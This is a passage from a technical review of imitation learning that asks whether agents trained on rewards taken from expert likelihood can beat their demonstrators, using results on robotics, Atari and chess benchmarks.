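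*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) uses a similar subtraction in robotics to control the reward in states the demonstrations don't cover. It clones a policy from the demonstrations and rewards the agent with α times the log of the ratio between that policy and a uniform one. The cloned policy is designed to revert to uniform in unfamiliar states, so the reward there is zero. In familiar states, actions the expert would take earn a positive reward and other actions earn a negative one.

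Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, used an improved version to refine pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot model, on six simulated manipulation tasks. The refined policy matched or beat the cloned policy on all six, and succeeded at least 90% of the time on five. This is good evidence that practice with such a reward corrects a cloned policy's mistakes, but weaker evidence about surpassing the demonstrators, because Scherer and colleagues compared the refined policy with other learned policies. In addition, the simulator's success flag ended each attempt, which gave the learner some information about the task that was not in the demonstrations.

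### EnergyFlow

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, tested more directly whether a reward taken from expert probabilities can teach a new agent. Their system, EnergyFlow, builds on diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in stages. To do this, a network learns the score, which is the direction in which a small change to the action most increases its log-probability. For a Boltzmann-rational expert,

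∇ₐ Q(s, a) = α × ∇ₐ ln π_E(a|s)

where ∇ₐ is the gradient with respect to the action. The proof takes one line: ln π_E is Q/α minus ln Z(s), and Z(s) doesn't depend on the action. The direction that makes an action more typical of the expert is therefore also the direction that raises its soft value.

Recovering a reward from these directions means adding them up along a path from one action to another. In an ordinary diffusion policy, the answer may depend on the path, and the implied preferences can run in a circle, with action 1 better than 2, 2 better than 3, and 3 better than 1. EnergyFlow rules this out by having the network output a single number, the energy, and computing the score as the energy's negative gradient. With perfect training, the energy is

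E(a, s) = −Q(s, a)/α + c(s)

where c(s) is an unknown amount that depends only on the state.

The offset c(s) cancels when we compare two actions in the same state, so the action with the lower energy has the higher soft value. When we compare actions in different states, the difference between their unknown offsets remains. Demonstrations show which action the expert prefers in a state, but not how good it is to be in that state. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards from different states, so an agent could get more reward by moving to states where the offset is favourable, even if it makes no progress there. The offset would be harmless if it had the form of potential-based shaping, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that it generally doesn't and may change the best policy.

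They solve this by centring the reward. In each state, they compute the average energy of 16 random actions and reward the agent for choosing an action with lower energy than that average. The unknown offset appears in both the action's energy and the average, so it cancels. However, the shaping theorem doesn't cover the centred reward, because this reward compares an action with random ones, whereas the soft advantage compares it with V(s).

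Ji and colleagues then trained agents for 200,000 steps on two simulated tasks from a benchmark called RoboMimic. In Square, a robot fits a square nut onto a peg. In Transport, two arms cooperate to move a hammer from a closed container to a bin on another table. They compared five rewards:

| Reward | Result on Square and Transport |
|---|---|
| Sparse task reward, given only for success | Slow and noisy early learning |
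| Raw energy | Early plateau |
| Centred energy | Close to the hand-designed dense reward |
| Hand-designed dense reward (the "oracle") | Near the top |
| Centred energy plus sparse task reward | Best |

Ji and colleagues suggest that the raw reward encouraged agents to stay in common states instead of making progress. They attribute centring's success to basing the reward on transitions between states, but their formula uses only the current state and action, so removing the offset seems a better explanation. The combined reward probably did best because the energy guided the agent at each step while the task reward encouraged it to finish the task.

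The experiment shows that whether a reward works can depend on how the designer extracts it, even when the model is the same. It doesn't show an agent surpassing its experts. In a separate test of settings on Square, reinforcement learning with the energy reward reached a success rate of 95.3%, the same as the policy Ji and colleagues had trained by imitation alone. The best-performing reward also included the true task signal.

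### Random errors and shared errors

An expert's most frequent action can be the best one even if the expert isn't exactly Boltzmann-rational. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers an expert who usually plays the best move but sometimes picks a move uniformly at random. With ten possible moves and a random choice 40% of the time, the best move has a probability of 64% and every other move has 4%. Even if the expert chose at random 90% of the time, the best move would have 19% and the others 9% each. In both cases, an agent that always takes the expert's most likely move would always play the best one.

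Summing log-likelihoods over several steps requires their sizes to be right as well as their order. The expert who errs 40% of the time makes a trivial slip as often as a disastrous one, so each has a log-probability of −3.22, compared with −0.45 for the best move. Suppose the agent must choose between a route with two trivial slips and a route with one disaster and one best move. The totals are −6.44 and −3.67, so it chooses the route with the disaster. A Boltzmann-rational expert's log-probabilities would reflect how bad the disaster was.

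*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, repeats without qualification the claim that imitation can't exceed the demonstrator's level. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, had already argued against treating human performance as such a limit. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of each position. If every expert faces the same situations equally often, a model that reproduces their pooled behaviour earns the average of their rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's. If the model instead favours its most likely outputs, it can outperform all of the experts when their errors differ, because choosing the most likely action works like a majority vote among many experts.

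Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They took about a billion human games played online in 2023, selected those between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, and trained a separate model on each set to predict the text of the next move. The models were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to establish its rating. When the models sampled moves with almost no randomness, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500, well above every player in their training data. The 1500 model did not significantly exceed 1500.

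Zhang and colleagues used cloning rather than a likelihood reward, but lowering the randomness is a form of sharpening, applied to each move separately. It helped mainly in a few positions. The 1000 model's estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

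The failure of the 1500 model fits the same explanation. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the 1500 set than in the sets with lower limits. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. The 1500-rated players lack knowledge that a vote among them can't supply. Zhang and colleagues also say that their result gives no evidence that the models found solutions a human expert couldn't have devised.

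If most experts make the same error, always choosing their most common move makes the error more frequent. Suppose 60% of players fall for the same trap and 40% find the right move. A model that reproduces their behaviour finds the right move 40% of the time, while a model that always chooses their most common move never finds it.

A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested these conditions with simulated experts who wrote about fictional facts. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. But with ordinary random sampling, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

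Abreu and colleagues also found that a model can get around shared misconceptions if experts write mostly about what they know. With enough such experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. In principle, this requires no sharpening. If lawyers answer only legal questions and cryptographers answer only questions about cryptography, the pooled answers are better than any one person's would be across both subjects. An exact copy of the pooled data then beats every individual expert, though it is no better than the data.

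The model could also combine facts that no single expert knew together, though less reliably. It answered 34% of the questions that required this, compared with 20% for a simple guessing method. None of these effects involves discovering a skill that the whole group lacks, and Abreu and colleagues leave such discovery outside their framework. Pooling experts therefore raises the limit on performance from what one expert can do to what the group collectively knows.

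### Habits and good-enough behaviour

A single expert can also make the same choice repeatedly for reasons unrelated to quality. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, draw on Herbert Simon's theory that people facing hard decisions often satisfice, or settle for behaviour they find acceptable. Formally, a satisficing demonstrator accepts any trajectory whose cost is below some threshold, which can change with experience or fatigue. Their example is a novice at a simulated moon-landing game who is content to land without crashing, even if the landing is slow and jerky.

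Among behaviours that meet the expert's threshold, frequency is weak evidence of quality. Suppose a commuter accepts any route that takes less than 45 minutes. On 80% of days they take a 38-minute route because it was the first one they learned, and on the other days they try alternatives that average 33 minutes, so their overall average is 37 minutes. An agent that maximises likelihood always takes the habitual route and averages 38. A designer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would wrongly infer that the habitual route was the best, and more recordings would increase their confidence in that error.

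Even an expert without bad habits does what is best for someone with the expert's abilities. Shah and colleagues point out that machines may have faster reactions, more precise control and better memory than the people they learn from. A human driver may sensibly leave a large gap behind the car ahead to allow for slow reactions, and a likelihood reward would train a machine to leave the same gap even though it doesn't need to.

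Shah and colleagues argue that neither cloning nor matching the demonstrator's average behaviour guarantees results that the demonstrator would find acceptable each time. Their method trains an agent to outdo the demonstrations on several measures, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation. The agent can try to do better than the demonstrator because the designer has specified which quantities should be small, and that information isn't in the frequencies of the expert's actions.

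### Scoring outcomes instead of actions

All the derivations above use the probability of the expert's action. Systems that learn from video instead use the probability of the next state or frame, which can favour predictable choices, as in the earlier two-door example. Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, show that this probability combines how likely the expert was to choose an action with how likely the environment was to respond as it did. The action and next-state probabilities are identical if each action always leads to its own distinct next state, but differ if the environment is random.

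Suppose no two actions can lead to the same state. The probability of a next state is then π_E(a|s) × P(s′|s, a), and averaging its logarithm over the possible outcomes of action a gives

average ln p_E(s′|s) = ln π_E(a|s) − entropy of the outcomes of a

The second term penalises actions with unpredictable outcomes, regardless of their value. For example, suppose a Boltzmann-rational expert with a temperature of 1 chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a gamble with an average reward of 2 that leads to one of ten equally likely states. The expert gambles 73% of the time and averages 1.73. Scored by the log-probability of the action, the gamble gets −0.31 and the safe action −1.31. Scored by the log-probability of the next state, the gamble drops by ln 10, or 2.30, to −2.62, while the safe action stays at −1.31. An agent that maximises the second score always chooses the safe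 action and gets a reward of 1, which is worse than the expert's average, even though the expert is exactly Boltzmann-rational.

Video can make the penalty much larger, because a frame contains many details that vary at random. A flickering light that is always in view affects every action equally, so it doesn't change the agent's choice. But if the agent can turn the camera away from the light, it gains likelihood by doing so.

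Jaegle and colleagues correct for the environment's randomness by training a second model on the agent's own observations and subtracting its log-probability from the expert model's. In the gambling example, each outcome of the gamble is one tenth as likely as the gamble itself under both models, so the factor of ten cancels. But the subtracted term also acts as an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, so the agent's best policy is now to gamble 73% of the time, as the expert does, which earns 1.73 on average.

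To remove the penalty without restoring the ceiling, a designer would have to subtract only the environment's part, ln P(s′|s, a). The agent could in principle learn this term from its own experience, since it knows which actions it took. In the gambling example, the reward for the gamble would return to −0.31, and an agent with no entropy bonus would always gamble and earn 2.

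## What have agents trained on expert likelihood actually scored?

In experiments with simulated robots and video games, agents trained on expert likelihood have scored above, at and below their expert's level. All three results are possible in theory, depending on the entropy weight, the expert's mistakes and whether the reward scores actions or video frames. The clearest example of an agent beating its expert is a simulated running robot that scored 38% higher. Most other agents came close to the expert or fell short, and much of the later work doesn't compare agents with their demonstrators.

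### VIPER on 28 tasks

Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 15 DeepMind Control Suite tasks, in which simulated bodies learn to balance, walk or run; seven Atari games; and six RLBench tasks, in which a simulated robot arm handles objects. For the main Control Suite and Atari experiments, they trained one video model per suite. One network compressed each frame into a grid of codes, and a second learned to predict the next frame's codes from up to 16 frames. The agents saw only images. Their reward was the log-probability of the codes plus an exploration bonus, and they never received the task's true reward.

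In the Control Suite, VIPER's agents scored slightly below Task Oracles, which are agents trained on the true reward. In Atari, they approached the oracles' scores. In both suites, they outscored agents trained on the same videos with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP).

The oracles in these two suites were also the demonstrators, so VIPER's agents came close to the demonstrator's level without passing it overall. The size of the shortfall is hard to interpret. The training videos included only the oracles' best 5% or 10% of attempts, so an agent slightly below an oracle's average is further below the attempts it learned from. But the Control Suite oracles had access to the simulation's full state, while VIPER's agents had to infer it from images, so the gap reflects both the reward and the agents' more limited information.

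In RLBench, VIPER's agents outperformed the Task Oracle, but the oracle was not their demonstrator. A motion planner supplied the 100 demonstrations per task, using full knowledge of the scene to compute the arm's path. The oracle was a separate agent that learned by trial and error from a sparse reward, which came only after a long sequence of correct actions. If, for example, the planner succeeded every time, the oracle 30% of the time and VIPER's agent 70% of the time, VIPER's agent would beat the oracle by a wide margin and still be well below its demonstrator. The RLBench result does show that a reward at every step, taken from expert videos, can teach an agent more than a true reward that it hardly ever receives.

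A VIPER agent learned to handle a saucepan with a Franka Panda arm, although no demonstration had shown that arm doing the task. This doesn't show that the agent beat a demonstrator, because there was no demonstrator's return for that arm and task to compare with.

### A simulated cheetah that outran its expert

Kim and colleagues report scores for agents and experts. Their system, Neural Density Imitation, learned to control five simulated bodies: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker, the four-legged Ant, and the Humanoid. The true reward depends mainly on how fast the body moves forward. The number of measurements describing the body's state ranges from 11 for Hopper to 376 for Humanoid.

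For each task, the researchers trained an expert on the true reward and recorded one attempt. They fitted a density model to the recorded state-action pairs and trained a new agent on the model's log-density plus an entropy bonus. They did this five times per task, with a new recording each time. From each run they kept the agent with the highest imitation reward, so they didn't select agents for their true scores.

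The experiments compared two density models. MADE predicts each measurement from the ones before it. The other, an energy-based model, gives the log-density only up to an unknown constant, which is enough here because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. The agents with the energy-based model did better overall, and the experiment on entropy weights used those agents.

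The software automatically set the weight on the part of the entropy bonus that rewards random actions. The researchers varied only λ_f, the weight on how well each state predicts the next. In the table, the number in brackets is the agent's KL divergence from the expert's choice of actions, averaged over the states the agent visited and scaled so that a random policy has a divergence of 1.

| Task | Expert's return | Agent, λ_f = 0.0001 | Agent, λ_f = 0.005 | Agent, λ_f = 0.1 |
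|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3567 ± 4 | 3506 ± 188 (0.15) | 3458 ± 210 (0.11) | 1057 ± 29 (0.78) |
| HalfCheetah | 4142 ± 132 | 5697 ± 805 (0.32) | 4511 ± 569 (0.17) | 103 ± 59 (1.41) |
| Walker | 5006 ± 472 | 5171 ± 157 (0.25) | 5061 ± 135 (0.22) | 2710 ± 501 (0.41) |
| Ant | 4362 ± 827 | 4158 ± 523 (0.51) | 4293 ± 431 (0.32) | −1021 ± 21 (2.41) |
| Humanoid | 5417 ± 2286 | 5752 ± 632 (0.41) | 5305 ± 555 (0.12) | 142 ± 50 (0.89) |

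At a weight of 0.005, no agent clearly beats its expert. The HalfCheetah agent scores 369 points more than its expert, but its scores vary by 569. The Walker agent's 55-point lead is negligible, and the other three agents score slightly below their experts. Kim and colleagues chose this weight because it gave expert-level scores and a close match to the expert's actions.

At 0.0001, the agent substantially outscores the expert on one of the five tasks, HalfCheetah, where it leads by 1,555 points, nearly twice the spread of its own scores. Its leads on Walker and Humanoid are smaller than the spread of the expert's scores, so they could be noise. On Hopper and Ant it still scores below the expert, but by less than the spread of its own scores.

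The divergences fit the theory of sharpening. On all five tasks, the agent with the lower weight is further from the expert. On four of them it also has a higher return, although only the increase on HalfCheetah is large. On Ant, the agent ends up furthest from its expert and has a lower return, so the objective does not guarantee that moving away from the expert raises the score.

At 0.1, the bonus overwhelms the likelihood reward. The HalfCheetah and Ant agents diverge from the expert even more than a random policy does, and the Ant agent's return of −1021 is far below the random policy's −70.

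### More recordings and a different starting point

Kim and colleagues also ran the experiment with 25 recordings per task and compared the results with behavioural cloning. In a further variant, they first trained the agent by cloning and then continued with the likelihood reward. These are the returns:

| Task | Expert | Cloning only | Likelihood reward | Cloning, then likelihood reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
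| Hopper | 3567 ± 4 | 3498 ± 103 | 3557 ± 109 | 3489 ± 73 |
| HalfCheetah | 4142 ± 132 | 4167 ± 95 | 5718 ± 294 | 4301 ± 155 |
| Walker | 5006 ± 472 | 4816 ± 196 | 5210 ± 105 | 5102 ± 77 |
| Ant | 4362 ± 827 | 3596 ± 214 | 4319 ± 107 | 4201 ± 153 |
| Humanoid | 5417 ± 2286 | 4905 ± 612 | 6113 ± 210 | 5501 ± 591 |

The HalfCheetah result with the likelihood reward alone is the strongest evidence in this work against the imitation ceiling. The agent outscored the expert by 1,576 points on average, which is more than five times the spread of its own scores and about twelve times the spread of the expert's, so it almost certainly beat the expert's best recorded attempt too. The cloned policy, trained on the same 25 recordings, scored almost exactly the same as the expert.

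Pretraining removes nearly all of the gain. The pretrained HalfCheetah agent scores 4301, only about one spread above the expert, and pretrained agents score lower on the other four tasks too. The starting policy doesn't change which policy is best under a given reward, so if the reward settings were the same, at least one of the two HalfCheetah agents had not found the best policy. Perhaps the pretrained agent began close to the expert, in a region where small changes lowered its reward, and stayed there. If so, an agent can stop at the expert's level because of how its training began, even if its reward would allow it to do better.

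The HalfCheetah agent's score was also further from the expert's 4142 with more recordings. At the default weight of 0.005, its return was 4511 with one recording and 5718 with 25. If that weight made the objective exact distribution matching, more data should have moved the score towards the expert's. The weight is therefore evidently not equivalent to λ = 1, for which the ceiling is exact.

On Humanoid, an agent could beat the expert's average in a different way, by falling less often. The expert's returns vary widely, with the same average and spread as if it scored about 6,380 on 85% of its attempts and zero on the rest because it fell over at once. If that were the pattern, an agent that never fell could beat the expert's average with a return of 6,113 while running slightly worse than the expert does on a good attempt. The published averages can't distinguish this from better running.

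### Why the likelihood favoured speed

To see what the density model had learned, Kim and colleagues sampled random states and actions from the range that the recordings covered. On four of the five tasks, faster states tended to have higher densities. For Humanoid, this held only for states in the recordings. The pattern makes sense because the experts were trying to move quickly and spent most of their time doing so. Rewarding an agent for being in states that were common in the recordings therefore also roughly rewarded it for speed.

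Kim and colleagues attribute the HalfCheetah agent's gain to the agent concentrating on the mode of the expert's behaviour. An expert that starts from rest and varies its speed passes through slow states as well as fast ones, so an agent could score higher by reaching the common, fast states sooner and leaving them less often. It's unclear whether this accounts for a gain of 38%. The density model may also have assigned high densities to speeds above any the expert reached, but the researchers didn't sample states outside the recorded range, so their test can't show whether it did.

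In either case, the gain depends on the task being one where the expert's most common states are also the valuable ones. A goalkeeper spends most of a match waiting, so an agent rewarded for being in a goalkeeper's most common states would learn to wait and might never dive for the ball.

### Why less entropy helped one system and broke another

VIPER seems to contradict these results. When Escontrela and colleagues removed its exploration bonus in Control Suite tasks, the agents' behaviour collapsed, and increasing the bonus's weight improved performance. For Neural Density Imitation, by contrast, reducing the weight of an entropy term by a factor of 50 produced the best single-recording score.

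Part of the explanation is that the two experiments changed different things. Kim and colleagues reduced one part of the entropy bonus but kept the part that rewards random actions, while Escontrela and colleagues set the weight of the exploration bonus to zero. The weights also aren't comparable, because the bonuses have different units.

The likelihoods also measure different things. Neural Density Imitation scores how common a state-action pair is in the expert's behaviour, while VIPER scores how predictable the next frame is from the frames before it. Suppose an expert stands still for 1% of a recording and spends the rest equally in 20 running poses. Standing still has a log-probability of −4.6 and each running pose −3.0, so Neural Density Imitation's reward favours running. Now suppose that a still frame follows another still frame 90% of the time, while the most likely pose after any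 running pose has a probability of 70%. The log-probabilities of the next frame are then −0.11 for remaining still and −0.36 for running, so VIPER's reward favours standing still, which the expert does only 1% of the time.

The bonuses also have different roles in training. VIPER's bonus in this experiment came from Plan2Explore, a method that trains several networks to predict what happens next and rewards the agent for going where their predictions differ. The bonus shrinks as the networks learn and their predictions converge, so it affects the agent's search for good behaviour more than it affects which behaviour is best in the end. Escontrela and colleagues added it because the most probable sequence can be very unlike typical behaviour, as with the coin that always lands heads, and because an agent can settle too early on a mediocre way of earning reward. Either problem could explain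 the collapse seen without the bonus, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) describe XIPER, a later system built on VIPER that lets an agent learn from videos of an expert with a different appearance. They varied the exploration weight on three tasks. Removing the exploration bonus improved performance on some but greatly reduced it on others, including Cheetah-run, and a weight of 1 gave the most consistent results. Cheetah-run uses a body much like HalfCheetah's, so the opposite results on the two suggest that the form of the reward matters here, as well as the task.

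The best weight for a novelty bonus also depends on the task. In *Diffusion Reward*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) combined a novelty bonus with a reward from a video model. On two tasks with a simulated robot hand, opening a door and using a hammer, performance was best when the bonus had a weight of 0.95 and the video reward 0.05, and it dropped sharply when either one dominated. For a task in which the hand manipulates a pen, they set the bonus weight to zero because a strong bonus could lead the hand to drop the pen. A designer without access to the true reward would have trouble choosing the weight for a given task.

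### Agents that stand still

When the likelihood reward goes wrong, the agent often stops moving. VIPER's agents did this in RLBench until Escontrela and colleagues trained the video model on every fourth frame. They suspected that the agents stopped because neighbouring frames differed so little and because the arm accelerated slowly at the start of each demonstration, which gave the model many nearly motionless frames to learn from.

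The researchers had the same problem when they replaced the video model with one that predicts a single summary of the next frame, where the reward depends on how close the prediction is. Agents often ended up in a stationary pose, which earned a high reward. The researchers point out that a model that scores each frame without looking at earlier ones would also encourage stillness on many tasks, since an agent could find one likely frame and stay there. Longer context improved performance, with diminishing returns.

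A comparison in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* may show the same effect. On the Walker Walk task, agents trained with Huang and colleagues' reward scored 28, while agents trained on the environment's own reward scored 640. On Hopper Stand, where the body only has to stay upright, Huang and colleagues' reward did better, scoring 776 against 646. Both tasks had distracting backgrounds, so the backgrounds alone don't explain the difference. A reward for predictable scenes may suit a task that consists of standing, but this is a guess from two tasks, and the comparison wasn't designed to test it.

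Recordings that contain the same movement in both directions can cause a related problem. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) trained simulated humanoids on recordings of human movement, using a reward that is high when a change from one body position to the next resembles a change in the recordings. If the recordings show an arm rising as often as falling, both changes earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't encourage the agent to complete the larger movement. They found that agents trained on such data tended to settle on locally good behaviour.

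### Rewards that depend on the wrong details

A video model learns to predict everything in the frame, including details unrelated to skill. In the Pong demonstrations, the expert never conceded a point, so the opponent's score was zero in every frame. When the agent conceded a point during training, the screen showed a score that never appeared in the demonstrations. The reward then became noisier and the agent played more erratically, even if it had been moving its paddle sensibly. Hiding the scoreboard from the video model made the learned play more stable.

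The model can also fail by leaving things out. Escontrela and colleagues warn that if the codes for each frame are too coarse, they can omit important objects, such as the ball in the Atari game Breakout. The model's likelihoods then can't directly reflect whether the paddle is in the right place.

Both errors are hard to detect from the likelihoods of expert videos alone. The Pong model could predict the expert's games well, since their scoreboards never showed a point for the opponent. The problem appeared only when a less skilled agent began to play, which is when the reward has to be useful.

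### False peaks on Ant

A density model can also assign high probability to behaviour that the expert never shows. This happened when Kim and colleagues fitted MADE to recordings of Ant. The density had spurious peaks, and the agents moved towards them. With one recording, the agents scored 555, while plain cloning, which uses no reward, scored 1425 and the expert scored 4362.

Adding data helped very little. With 25 recordings, the MADE agent scored 1023 on Ant, while an agent with the energy-based model scored 4319. Pretraining helped much more, raising the MADE agent's score to 4014 with a single recording. An agent that starts near the expert's behaviour can reach a true peak in the density before it encounters a false one.

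The opposite happened on HalfCheetah, where cloning the expert first removed most of the agent's lead. Starting near the expert can protect an agent from errors in the reward, but it can also keep the agent from improving on the expert. A designer who can't see the true scores doesn't know which effect will dominate.

The Ant result also makes HalfCheetah's success harder to interpret, because in both cases the agent found high-density behaviour that differed from the expert's. This behaviour was much better than the expert's on HalfCheetah but much worse on Ant. Kim and colleagues used the imitation reward to choose the best agent from each run, but it did not show that the Ant agents had failed.

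### Low rewards for good behaviour

Low reward for good but unfamiliar behaviour is the most directly relevant of these failures to the imitation ceiling. Huang and colleagues tested for it on seven tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated problems for a robot arm with a gripper. They trained a VIPER-style model on expert videos and compared its rewards for those videos with its rewards for new ones. The new videos received much lower rewards, although both sets showed optimal behaviour.

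The model had partly learned to recognise particular recordings. An agent that discovered a better method than the expert's would produce videos at least as unfamiliar as these, so it would probably receive low rewards too and have a reason to abandon that method.

Huang and colleagues responded by changing both the model and the reward. Their system uses a diffusion model and rewards the agent when the model is confident about what comes next. In symbols, the reward is the negative of the conditional entropy,

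−H = average of ln p(next frame | recent frames), over next frames drawn from the model

A standard likelihood reward uses the frame that actually follows, while this one averages over the frames that the model predicts. If the model assigns a probability of one half to each of two next frames, the reward is −0.69, whatever the agent does next. The agent's action affects its reward only later, by changing the frames that the next prediction is based on. So the agent is rewarded for reaching situations in which the model can predict the expert's next move, which is a looser requirement than making that move.

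After the change, unseen expert videos received nearly the same reward as familiar ones. Replacing likelihood with entropy helped even with the older type of video model, and using the diffusion model helped further. A good but unrecorded attempt is therefore more likely to earn a high reward. However, every unseen video in the test came from an expert, so the test doesn't show what reward behaviour better than any expert's would receive.

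Unfamiliar appearance can have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues used videos of orange bodies to train grey ones. VIPER performed fairly well despite the change of colour, but its performance collapsed when the learner's body was thicker than the expert's. XIPER first translates each image of the learner into an image of the expert and then computes the likelihood. This usually solved the problem, but the translation had to be accurate. On a pole-balancing task, a modest loss of image quality caused complete failure.

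### What later systems measured

Work since VIPER has extended these rewards to harder tasks and more varied data, but it offers little new evidence on whether agents can beat their demonstrators, in most cases because of how the researchers measured success.

Diwan and colleagues scored NEAR mainly by how closely an agent's poses matched those of the human it was imitating. No agent can beat the demonstrator on this measure, because the demonstrator's own error is zero by definition. NEAR's average error for walking was 0.51, the same as AMP's. NEAR did slightly better than AMP on running and worse on punching, a martial arts crane pose, a mummy-style walk and a spinning kick. The mummy walk and the kick each had only one recording, which was too little for NEAR to model the distribution of the human's movements well. AMP suffered less because its discriminator only has to separate the agent's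 movements from the human's, not model the human's in full.

The second measure was smoothness, and the target was again the human's value. In the crane pose, the human scored −12.28 and the NEAR agent scored −6.6. Values closer to zero indicate smoother movement, so the agent was smoother than the human, and the comparison counts this as an error. That is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce a style of movement, but it means that any improvement on the demonstrator would count as a failure to imitate.

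NEAR also had trouble because its reward changed during training. The researchers added different amounts of noise to the expert data so that even a beginner's movements would earn an informative reward, then reduced the noise as the agent improved. In the later stages, each change in noise could suddenly lower the reward for movements that had been earning more. Adding a reward for the task itself made training steadier. It also brought the poses in walking and running closer to the human's, though the movements became less human in other respects, such as smoothness.

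Huang and colleagues measured success rates on ten tasks with robot arms and hands. Their agents did 38% better than the best competing learning method on Meta-World and 35% better on Adroit, the suite with the robot hand. The researchers don't compare the agents with the scripted programs and trained policies that made the demonstrations. If a demonstrator almost always succeeds, an agent can hardly exceed its success rate. The agents also received the true reward for completing the task, which Huang and colleagues call crucial for complex tasks, so even beating a demonstrator would not have shown what expert video can achieve by itself.

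In the same experiments, VIPER did worse than AMP, the reverse of Escontrela and colleagues' finding. Huang and colleagues suggest that VIPER's log-likelihoods varied so much in size that they outweighed the novelty bonus. Rescaling the likelihoods helped, but VIPER still did worse than Huang and colleagues' own method. In Yang and colleagues' tests, which used a different learning algorithm and no task reward, likelihood rewards again beat adversarial ones on most tasks. The ranking of these methods evidently depends heavily on experimental details.

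*Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* reports some of the largest gains. Its system, GenReward, uses a video generator to show the completed task, then rewards an agent for producing similar video and for moving towards a key frame. Compared with an agent that learned from the environment's reward alone, GenReward raised the average return from 154 to 814 for placing an object on a shelf and from 398 to 822 for picking objects out of a bin. The generated videos drew on recordings of real robots in other settings. No demonstrator performed the simulated tasks, so there was no demonstrator's level for the agents to surpass.

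GenReward is also further from a pure likelihood reward than its predecessors, because it measures similarity to a goal and adds the environment's own reward. One experiment suggests how much the environment's reward may matter. It used faulty generated videos in which objects jumped from place to place, a kind of error that *Robotic Video World Models* lists among the field's main unsolved problems. The agent couldn't have copied these videos exactly, yet it scored 574, compared with 454 for the environment's reward alone and 796 with better videos. An agent that also receives the true reward can use a video as a rough hint and ignore what is impossible or unhelpful in it.

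XIPER stays closer to the original method, training agents with a likelihood reward and an exploration bonus but no true reward. Its agents outscored the competing methods on most tasks, and on Cheetah-run the likelihood reward correlated closely with the true reward across 100 expert and random attempts. Yang and colleagues compare the agents with other learning methods but not with the expert, so their results don't show an agent surpassing its demonstrator. The correlation also leaves open whether one could, because it shows only that the reward separates expert behaviour from random movement. An agent already as good as the expert needs a reward that separates good behaviour from better.

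On the one task with a published comparison, EnergyFlow's agents only equalled a policy trained by imitation. *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (September 2026) pairs the agent's recent movements with similar expert movements and learns a score from how the next frames compare, rather than using likelihood. Its agents therefore test a different kind of resemblance to the expert. HalfCheetah remains the clearest case of an agent trained on a likelihood reward beating its demonstrator.

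## How do methods that surpass their demonstrators get the extra information?

Neural Density Imitation's fast cheetah is unusual among agents trained on a likelihood reward, but other kinds of imitation learning regularly beat their demonstrators, sometimes by a factor of ten. These methods give the agent something that a plain record of expert behaviour lacks: a ranking of the demonstrations, a bonus for novelty, the identity of each demonstrator, or the true reward. Some also help the agent in ways the researchers didn't intend, such as rewarding it for staying alive, which helps a lot in many video games.

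### A ranking gives the reward a direction

Suppose three recordings show a robot running at 2, 4 and 6 metres per second. A bell curve fitted to those speeds peaks at 4. The log-density is 0.75 lower at 6 than at the peak, and 3 lower at 8, so an agent that maximises the log-density runs at 4. If a person then ranks the run at 6 as the best and the run at 2 as the worst, the simplest reward that agrees with this ranking rises with speed, and an agent that maximises that reward tries to run at 8 or faster.

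Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a system called T-REX on this idea. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and the sum over a recording is the recording's predicted return, R. For recordings i and j, the network's probability that j is the better one is

P(j beats i) = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

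Training lowers −ln P for pairs in which j ranks higher. If the network predicts a return of 1 for the worse recording and 3 for the better one, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it swaps the two predictions, the loss is 2.13. A reward of zero everywhere is a standing problem for inverse reinforcement learning because it makes any demonstration look optimal. Here, though, it gives a P of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, which training can reduce. After this stage, a new agent learns from the frozen reward by trial and error, as it would from a likelihood reward.

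The added information is small. For each of eight Atari games, the researchers took 12 recordings from a program at successive stages of learning and ranked them by true score. The ranking settles 66 pairwise comparisons, but 12 recordings have only about 479 million possible orders, so it contains less information than 29 yes-or-no answers. The researchers turned it into 6,000 training pairs by cutting short clips from the recordings. The clip from the higher-ranked recording always started no earlier in the game than the other clip, which encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses and so gives a further hint about the task.

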